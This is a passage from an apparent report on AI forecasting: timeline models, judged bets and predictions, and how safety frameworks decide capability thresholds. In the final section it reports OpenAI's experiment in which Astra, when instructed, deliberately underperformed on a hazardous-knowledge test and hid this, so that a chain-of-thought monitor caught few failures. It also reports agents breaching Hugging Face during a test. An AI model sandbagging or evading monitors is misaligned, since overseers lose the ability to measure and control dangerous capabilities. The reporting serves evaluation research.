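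Their main reason is METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI already speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

They checked the new date in several ways. Extrapolating the quality of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Among runs of their full model in which the boost reached 1.7 by November, the median date was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the boost to be only 1.2 in May.

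Most of these dates fall in 2027, which somewhat supports the forecast, but several of the methods rely on the same estimate from one company. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were only a factor of 1.3. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, which is much closer to what the August model predicted. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of where the model went wrong highly preliminary.

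The November forecast of white-collar automation need not conflict with Metaculus's median of April 2030 for general AI, because the milestones differ. Metaculus's milestone requires AI to direct a robot building a model Ferrari, and AI could do every office job and still be unable to do that. The Metaculus forecasters also have to allow for regulation and war, while the November forecast sets deliberate slowdowns aside.

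### Changed minds and changed milestones

A forecast date can move because the forecaster has learned something about AI or because the definition of the milestone has changed. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. New data accounted for part of the change, and another part came from lowering the model's required time horizon from three years to one.

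That reduction is about 1.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.3 months, it would bring the date forward by roughly seven months, more than a third of the total change. The share would be smaller if growth speeds up. The written definition of an automated coder stayed the same, so the reduction reflects a new opinion about what the job requires. That is a legitimate reason to change a forecast, but it isn't evidence that AI is progressing faster.

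A published date can also move when nobody has changed their mind. In January 2026, after news articles misreported the group's earlier updates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their estimates had shifted gradually. To reduce confusion, the model's website began to show Kokotajlo's settings by default instead of Lifland's. Based on the two men's August medians, such a switch would make the displayed date 26 months earlier.

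A forecaster who changes milestones can separate the effect of the new definition from the effect of new evidence by first updating the date for the old milestone. Kokotajlo's forecasts allow a rough version of this. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 for an automated coder and about the end of 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher, some 13 months later. By November, the forecast for the researcher had moved into 2027. The evidence had brought that date forward by up to two years, but anyone comparing the August headline about coders with the November headline about researchers would have seen 2027 both times.

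## How dated predictions and bets were judged

By early December 2026, the deadlines of four well-known predictions about AI had passed, and a fifth was weeks away. The predictions range from two percentages in an online discussion to a company's public goal. Judging each one meant comparing a few words with what had happened, and the verdict often depended on how the judge interpreted the wording.

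### One bit for an Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how powerful AI will arrive. In November 2021 they looked for a nearer-term event they also disagreed about, and found one involving the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A few months later, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's IMO could win gold under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

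Both thought gold unlikely, so no result could prove either of them right. It could only move some credit from one to the other, which Christiano measured in bits:

credit = log₂(winner's probability / loser's probability)

The score compares the probabilities that Yudkowsky and Christiano gave to what actually happened. Yudkowsky gave a gold 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so if there is a gold, Yudkowsky gets log₂(0.16 / 0.08), or 1 bit. If there is no gold, Christiano gets log₂(0.92 / 0.84), about an eighth of a bit. One bit means that someone who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano thought it would also be reasonable to update much less, since neither of them had thought hard about the question.

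Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which left him room to claim more credit afterwards. Christiano asked for a higher number in advance and, when Yudkowsky didn't give one, treated the forecast as exactly 16%. A forecast of 32% would have gained Yudkowsky two bits if there was a gold and lost him 0.44 bits if there wasn't.

Christiano had said beforehand that a silver would earn Yudkowsky nothing, so Google DeepMind's 2024 result, one point short of gold, didn't count. When OpenAI announced its gold-level score in July 2025, a prediction market on the question jumped to 93%. It later resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

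Yudkowsky and Christiano had also used different deadlines. Yudkowsky once spoke of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which could include an AI built after the July contest. In a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the stricter reading, which required an AI built before the contest. The July results made the difference irrelevant. The Grand Challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day. That condition would have reversed the verdict, because the best publicly available models that summer scored below bronze, but Yudkowsky had rejected it in advance, so it didn't apply.

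Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the "hardest" problem. This meant problem 6, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it meant problem 3. The exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five students solved, but failed on problem 3. Without the exception, only the time limit would have kept AlphaProof's result from counting. In 2025 the "hardest" problem was problem 6, and both companies' models failed to solve it.

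The 2025 gold medal is limited evidence of AI capability. Christiano had written that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, but that he would change his mind less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. He also expected gold medals to be a noisy signal, because four contests gave AI four chances at a set of problems that suited it. The 2025 set suited it fairly well, since five of the problems were easy to medium in difficulty.

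### The bet that Alexander won twice

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would master compositionality, meaning the ability to put the parts of a scene together as the prompt describes. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms. On 1 June 2025, Alexander and Vitor would give the best generator of the day five prompts, including one for a llama with a bell on its tail and one for a fox wearing lipstick, and it would make ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

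Despite the strict wording, an unreliable generator could pass, because only the best of ten attempts counted. A generator that got each scene right in one image out of fifteen would have an even chance on each prompt, and so an even chance of winning the bet. At one image in ten, its chance of winning would be about 77%.

In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had drawn three of the scenes. Commenters objected, and Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, had its staff judge the pictures.

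| Date | Generator | Scenes correct | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing |

The two Imagen verdicts differ by two scenes, although the pictures were the same. Surge AI's judges thought the llama's bell looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so Alexander had asked for robots instead, and he was lenient about a robot farmer that didn't look much like a farmer. Another Google generator drew two scenes correctly and a third on its eleventh attempt, so by Alexander's own count it would also have passed if one more image had been allowed.

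Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait for the full three years. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) still gave a 90% chance that Surge AI's head, Edwin Chen, would judge that a model had won early, during 2023. The question resolved no. Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reported that the generator got nine of ten cat pictures right but still failed to draw bells on tails and foxes in lipstick. Repeated attempts help much less when a model nearly always succeeds on one prompt and nearly always fails on another.

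By June 2025, the details of the judging no longer affected the verdict, because GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try. Gwern accepted the basketball as red, allowing for the picture's yellow tint, but rejecting it would still have left four correct scenes.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus grants that Alexander won the bet but denies that this shows AI has mastered compositionality. The objection is fair, because five prompts can't establish a general ability, and GPT-4o still failed a longer prompt that Alexander tried in his own post. But Vitor had expected the problem to require something close to human-level AI, and three years of ordinary progress were enough to meet the terms he and Alexander had accepted.

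### Whose code, and which lines?

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months we "may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The six-month limit for the 90% prediction was 10 September 2025.

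Amodei did not say whose code his prediction covered. He introduced it with the words "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own work, but he was answering a question about jobs across the economy. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* took the wider reading and concluded at the six-month mark that the prediction had not come true, although AI's share of code across industries would be extremely hard to measure.

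About a month after the deadline, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the prediction false, even on the more generous reading. It counted merged code, meaning code added to a shared code base, and drew on public statements and private conversations with employees. AI wrote around 90% of the merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but the company average was more like 50%. Counting every useful line, including scripts run once and thrown away, would bring the share closer to 90%.

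Amodei judged the prediction differently. In September he put the share at "70, 80, 90%". In a later interview he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether this meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

By January 2026 the facts had changed. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. In March, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) conceded that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines of code everywhere. The blog post had been planned a year earlier, when it was expected to be funny.

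| Code that counts | By September 2025 | By March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | yes | yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | perhaps | yes, if Cherny is right |
| All merged code at Anthropic | no | yes, if Cherny is right |
| All code in the world | no | perhaps |

For Anthropic's merged code, Amodei's confident prediction of 90% was wrong, and his hedged prediction of "essentially all" was probably right. No outcome could have refuted the hedged prediction, because he said only that it "may" happen. Neither Cherny's statement nor Amodei's came with a published counting method, which Redwood Research had asked Anthropic to provide.

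Some critics would reject all four rows. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei*, one participant graded the prediction "False in the relevant sense" because lines of code are a poor measure, and a simple script can generate any number of them. Another replied that lines are a natural measure of how much code there is. Amodei's words fit the second view better, but the first objection matters to anyone who wants to know how much work AI is doing. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to write code of very little value.

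### Overtaken within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra explains that extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because growth might have sped up.

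Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Cotra withdrew the January forecast within weeks and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. If the January forecast followed a bell curve in the number of doublings, fitted to its median and 80th percentile, it gave only about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. Most of the error came from the choice of trend. At METR's 89-day doubling time since 2024, a five-hour horizon in November 2025 would grow to about 114 hours by the end of 2026.

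METR measured a time horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours, the model is well above Cotra's January median and at her 80th percentile. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have passed 24 hours in about June, half a year before her deadline.

The revised forecast is much closer. At the same growth rate, 40 hours in early September becomes about 85 hours on 31 December and 100 in late January 2027. If a working week is counted as 50 hours, the figure for 31 December is 106. The verdict changes at a working week of about 47 hours, but the measurement is too uncertain to support such a fine distinction.

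The new measurements also use a different set of tasks. Cotra's revised forecast was about "the sorts of software tasks in METR's suite", and she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the answer. Someone judging the forecast will have to decide whether the new tasks are of the same sort, and whether a model released in December counts if METR publishes its horizon in January.

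### OpenAI marks its own intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) also quotes his warning that the company might "totally fail". Human interns vary widely in ability, so the goal needed a definition. In March 2026, according to The Decoder, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days".

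The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave an early, informal yes in July. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reported that he said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki's description in March had mentioned neither "well-defined" tasks nor human direction. Both conditions are reasonable for an intern, but they make the goal easier to meet. Fortune (2026) reported the claim, noting that OpenAI had used its own metrics.

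The post includes plenty of evidence that researchers use AI heavily. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. However, this measures how long agents run, and an agent can run for hours without achieving anything. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could distort the success rate if those tasks were unusually hard.

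Success rates, as measured by the classifier, had generally risen since January. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The claim was about tasks of a few days, for which agents would presumably need more help.

In November OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

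| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI missed its goal if an intern must finish most half-day tasks without help, but it could well have met the goal if an intern may ask for directions, as real interns do. The verdict also depends on the type of work, since agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

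METR's result for Astra is the best outside support for OpenAI's claim because a working week is longer than "a few days", though METR's measure requires success on only half the tasks. An outsider could check the claim more directly by collecting research tasks that had taken people two to five days and fixing the list before any agent saw it. Agents and human interns would both do the tasks, with every intervention recorded, and researchers from elsewhere would mark the results without knowing which had done the work.

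### Six months either way

Moving the deadlines by six months changes several of these verdicts. In the table, Amodei's prediction is judged by Anthropic's merged code. The intern is judged by a stricter test than OpenAI's own, which is success without help on half of all tasks lasting four to eight hours.

| Prediction | Six months earlier | Actual deadline | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
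| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | no | yes | yes |
| Three of five scenes by June 2025 | borderline | yes | yes |
| 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2025 | no | no | probably yes |
| 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | borderline | yes | yes |
| 100-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | no | too close to call | probably yes |
| Research intern by September 2026, strict test | no | no | probably yes |

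The last entry assumes that the odds of success keep growing as they did between March and October. Unaided success on the longer tasks would then pass 50% around February 2027 and reach about 57% in March.

When a prediction is judged only by its deadline, coming true a few months late counts the same as never coming true. Redwood Research expected AI to write 90% of Anthropic's code nine to fifteen months after Amodei's statement, so Amodei was probably off by three to nine months. Anyone who looked only at the September deadline would have called a person right for saying that AI would never write most of a company's code, though that prediction was much further from the truth.

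Near misses are also common when progress is fast. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and has reached only half the required length at the deadline, the forecast is off by less than four months. Such a forecast is nearly as useful for planning as a correct one.

### Early answers and interested judges

A prediction that something will happen by a certain date can come true at any time before then, but it can't fail until the date arrives, so an early "no" is provisional. Repeated checks make a mistaken "yes" more likely, just as repeated tests make a mistaken first crossing of a pass mark more likely. Later checks could correct the mistake, but people tend to stop checking once they have a "yes".

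Alexander's premature claim of success was unusually easy to correct because the terms named a judge and a test date three years away, Surge AI had examined the pictures, and Alexander was willing to admit the mistake publicly. Amodei's "absolutely true" stayed in circulation longer because news articles repeated it without the qualification he added moments later. Redwood Research had to piece together the correction months after the original prediction.

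When a prediction's terms are vague, the judge can choose how to read them, and judges often prefer one outcome. Alexander counted three correct scenes where Surge AI's staff counted one. Amodei counted the teams that had reached 90%, and OpenAI wrote the definition that its own system met. Independent critics may also have a stake. The person who wrote Redwood Research's analysis, for example, had predicted that Amodei would be wrong. Having a stake doesn't make a judge's verdict false, but a judge who rules against their own side is easier to believe, which is why Christiano's confirmation of the Olympiad result is convincing.

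### Scoring every deadline at once

Most of these problems become smaller when a forecaster gives probabilities for many dates and someone scores all of them. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by time *t*, and let *O*(*t*) be 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The continuous ranked probability score is

score = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *O*(*t*))² d*t*

For any single deadline, the squared difference is the Brier score for the question "Will it happen by then?" The integral adds these scores over every possible deadline, so nobody has to choose one. The result is in units of time, and lower is better.

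Amodei's prediction shows how much this can matter. Redwood Research interpreted it as a median of about 4.5 months, with a 65% chance of success within six months. A bell curve that fits these numbers has a standard deviation of about four months. In a hypothetical comparison, a sceptic's forecast has a median of three years and a standard deviation of one year, and AI is writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code after ten months.

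| Forecaster | Chance given to six months | Brier score at six months | Score over all deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, as interpreted | 65% | 0.42 | 3.6 months |
| Sceptic | 0.6% | under 0.001 | 19 months |

The sceptic easily beats the other forecaster on the six-month question but does more than five times worse over all deadlines, because the sceptic was confident for most of three years that something would not happen when it already had. A forecaster with a median of 12 months and a standard deviation of three months would beat both, scoring about 1.2 months.

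The same method works for quantities. A forecast that the time horizon will reach 24 hours counts as correct whether the result is 25 hours or 250, but Cotra's percentiles show that 250 would have astonished her. The percentiles also let her see within weeks that her forecast was too low and too narrow, ten months before anyone could have judged it right or wrong. Christiano and Yudkowsky could have learned more by giving probabilities for every score in every year. DeepMind's 28 points in 2024 would then have counted as evidence, even though they were one point short of the threshold.

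A score over all deadlines still needs a date for the event. If one person thinks AI reached the point of writing 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2025 and another thinks it was January 2026, their scores for Amodei will differ. With the same curve, the September date gives a score of about 1.1 months, while the January date gives 3.6. That difference is smaller than a change from "right" to "wrong", and it is in proportion to the four months they disagree about.

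Forecasters also have to state their probabilities, and Amodei never gave any. The 65% is Redwood Research's guess at what he meant by "I think", and a listener who took the phrase to mean 90% would score him more harshly.

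## How safety frameworks decide that a model has crossed a line

AI companies use documents called frontier safety frameworks to set out how they decide whether a model is dangerous. That decision determines which safeguards the model needs before people can use it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

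### From a threat to a decision

An AI company's safety framework starts with a threat, such as a small group making a biological weapon. The company then sets a capability threshold by describing a model ability that would make the threat much more serious. Testing that ability directly would mean having someone make the weapon, so the company picks safer tests instead and chooses a score on each that will count as a warning. Its leaders then consider the scores alongside other evidence and decide which safeguards to apply.

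The companies use different terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, calls its two levels "High" and "Critical". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 8 July 2026, lists "capability or usage" thresholds. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "Critical Capability Levels" and "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" that a model is meant to hit before it reaches one of those levels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mean different things by "Critical", so a model can reach one of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and still be only High by OpenAI's standard.

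OpenAI and Anthropic set similar thresholds for biology. The lower one covers helping people with little expertise make known weapons, and the higher one covers new weapons. Anthropic's higher threshold describes a model that could replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, on a well-funded team.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the chain works for the lower threshold. OpenAI hypothesizes that a novice's main obstacle is a lack of practical laboratory skill, so it tests whether the model can work out why experiments fail. It takes the alarm scores, which it calls "indicative thresholds", from the performance of human experts. Astra refused many of the questions, and OpenAI also calculated the score with every refusal counted as a success.

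| Test | Alarm score | Astra's score | With refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the four alarm scores if refusals count as failures and three if they count as successes. The multiple-choice test has 60 questions, so the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Leaving out the refused questions, as the biosecurity group SecureBio does in its tests, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the alarm score. OpenAI counts refusals as successes. This is the most cautious of the three methods, and it makes sense here because someone who got around the refusals would have access to whatever the model knows.

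OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says that laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion. The weakest step in the assessment is inferring the threat from the test results. A model that beats most experts on written questions may give a beginner little help at a laboratory bench, or the beginner may be held back by something the tests don't cover.

### Ruling in and ruling out

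When results are ambiguous, the verdict depends on what the company has to prove. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate on a dangerous task, and a model succeeds once in 12 attempts. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. A company that has to show the rate is above 10% will say that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, while one that has to show the rate is below 10% will have to treat the model as if it had.

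The table applies both standards, allowing a 5% chance of error.

| Test result | Danger must be ruled in | Danger must be ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 29 attempts | not crossed | not crossed |
| 0 successes in 12 attempts | not crossed | treat as crossed |
| 1 success in 12 attempts | not crossed | treat as crossed |
| 4 successes in 12 attempts | crossed | crossed |

Twelve attempts cannot rule out the danger, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 12 more than a quarter of the time. The two standards therefore give companies opposite incentives. A company can avoid extra safeguards by testing very little if danger must be ruled in, but only by testing thoroughly if danger must be ruled out.

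In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began to require the company to show that a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from every threshold before the model could keep the lower safeguards, called ASL-2. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model could give people with basic technical training serious help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that the model could do so. If the policy had required proof of danger, the same evidence would have left Opus 4 with the lower safeguards.

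OpenAI made a similar decision in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It had no definite evidence that the model reached the High level for cyberattack skills, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to the first model that the company "treated as High" in cybersecurity, a more careful claim than that the model was High. People often drop that distinction when they repeat the claim. Anyone who uses such decisions to date AI's progress will place it too early, because a cautious company acts before it is sure that a model has reached the level.

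### Astra, from August to December

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A hardened system is one whose owners have added strong protections.

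OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, suggested that no leading company had previously slowed down because of its own model's abilities.

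The threshold caused only part of the delay. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident and held back larger training runs for longer.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the new verdict and the limits on who could use the most advanced cybersecurity features. OpenAI made the model generally available two days after the announcement. Much of the extra security had started in August, when OpenAI was still unsure whether Astra met the threshold.

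Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had read about some of them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on this version, still far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

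OpenAI's security experts also set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours it had broken into the browser. The experts would have recorded this as a success against a hardened target if they hadn't checked their copy and found that it lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

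The wording allows another verdict. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. OpenAI has good evidence for that part of the definition if an up-to-date mainstream browser counts as hardened, but the first condition isn't met if only Irregular's toughest targets count. OpenAI also hasn't put a number on "many", and it described only two of its own targets in any detail.

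The best test of the second condition came in December. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an AISI paper, explains that the network's designers reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run.

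Eleven successes in 11 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 76% on that network and in that setup. The setup somewhat favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than intended. AISI still considers the result support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models, and a model that succeeded in every run is unlikely to be far from meeting the second condition.

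This independent evidence came three months after Astra's release. If OpenAI had waited for it before applying the stricter safeguards, the model would have been public all autumn without them. OpenAI also lost time because of the rating and was limited in what it could sell, which makes the rating more credible than the company's verdict on its research intern.

### When the safety tests run out

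Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". No model had finished the institute's easier network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in only three of ten attempts.

Once models saturate a test, it can't be used to rule out a dangerous capability, though it can still help show that a model has one. OpenAI has retired the two automated tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity because models had saturated them. It may also retire two of the four biology tests in the table above, both of which Astra passed after the adjustment for refusals.

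Replacing a test means choosing a new alarm score. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used three new tests for Astra and kept one old one. All four ask the model to predict how proteins or viruses behave in experiments. OpenAI admits that setting thresholds for the new ones is "difficult", and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra stayed below the alarm score on all four tests. It came closest on the old test, scoring 0.53 against an alarm score of 0.60, almost exactly what GPT-5.6 Sol had scored. A different panel of experts might have picked 0.50, which would have set off the alarm for both models.

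In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for one of the company's thresholds at the time, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could replace such a researcher, even with three months of work on better tools.

The answers of 16 employees of the company under assessment are a weak basis for ruling out a capability, even though staff who use a model every day know things about it that no fixed test captures. Their answers also depend on how each of them pictures an entry-level researcher, and on the three-month limit. Someone who expected the model to reach that level in five months would have answered no.

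Ruling out a capability also assumes that the model isn't sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag unprompted. Still, the possibility makes every low score weaker evidence. It doesn't affect high scores, because a model can't fake a success such as breaking into a network.

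### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. These revisions changed the thresholds or what follows from them:

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | An overall argument replaces fixed tests, and a threshold for AI research is added |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | The AI research threshold splits into entry-level work and dramatic acceleration |
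| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Complete rewrite |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | New wording for automated research |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | New wording for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | New wording for automated research again |

Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February. The company had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if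 careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

The current policy no longer has a threshold for entry-level research. A model now crosses the line for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically because of automation. "Dramatic" means at least double both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the work. The doubling must also plausibly be due to automation and seem likely to speed up progress further.

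METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has become about twice as fast, which is close to the doubling that Anthropic's policy sets as its threshold. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the pace has doubled, and METR's baseline may not be the one the policy requires. The policy also mixes the two burdens of proof. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" a doubling, which is closer to having to show that the threshold has been crossed, but automation only has to be a plausible cause.

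Version 3.4 also made the threshold harder to reach by basing it on the overall pace of progress, not on AI's contribution alone. Suppose an index of AI ability used to rise by 10 points a year, and AI now doubles the pace of research. If nothing else changes, the index rises by 20 points a year and the model may cross the line. If other sources of progress have slowed and would give only 5 points on their own, the index still rises by 10 and the model doesn't cross, even though AI contributes the same doubling. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, which a steady pace doesn't show. That is reasonable for this purpose, but it means a model can stay below the threshold while AI does a great deal of the research.

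The new policy also requires Anthropic to produce a risk report every three to six months, arguing how dangerous its models are with their safeguards in place. In October 2026, METR published a review of one such argument, that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason gets weaker as new models become more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The verdict of "low risk" therefore holds if a best guess is enough, but the part of the argument that relies on the models' good behaviour fails if Anthropic has to rule out misalignment.

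In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden leap in ability.

### How early the alarm should sound

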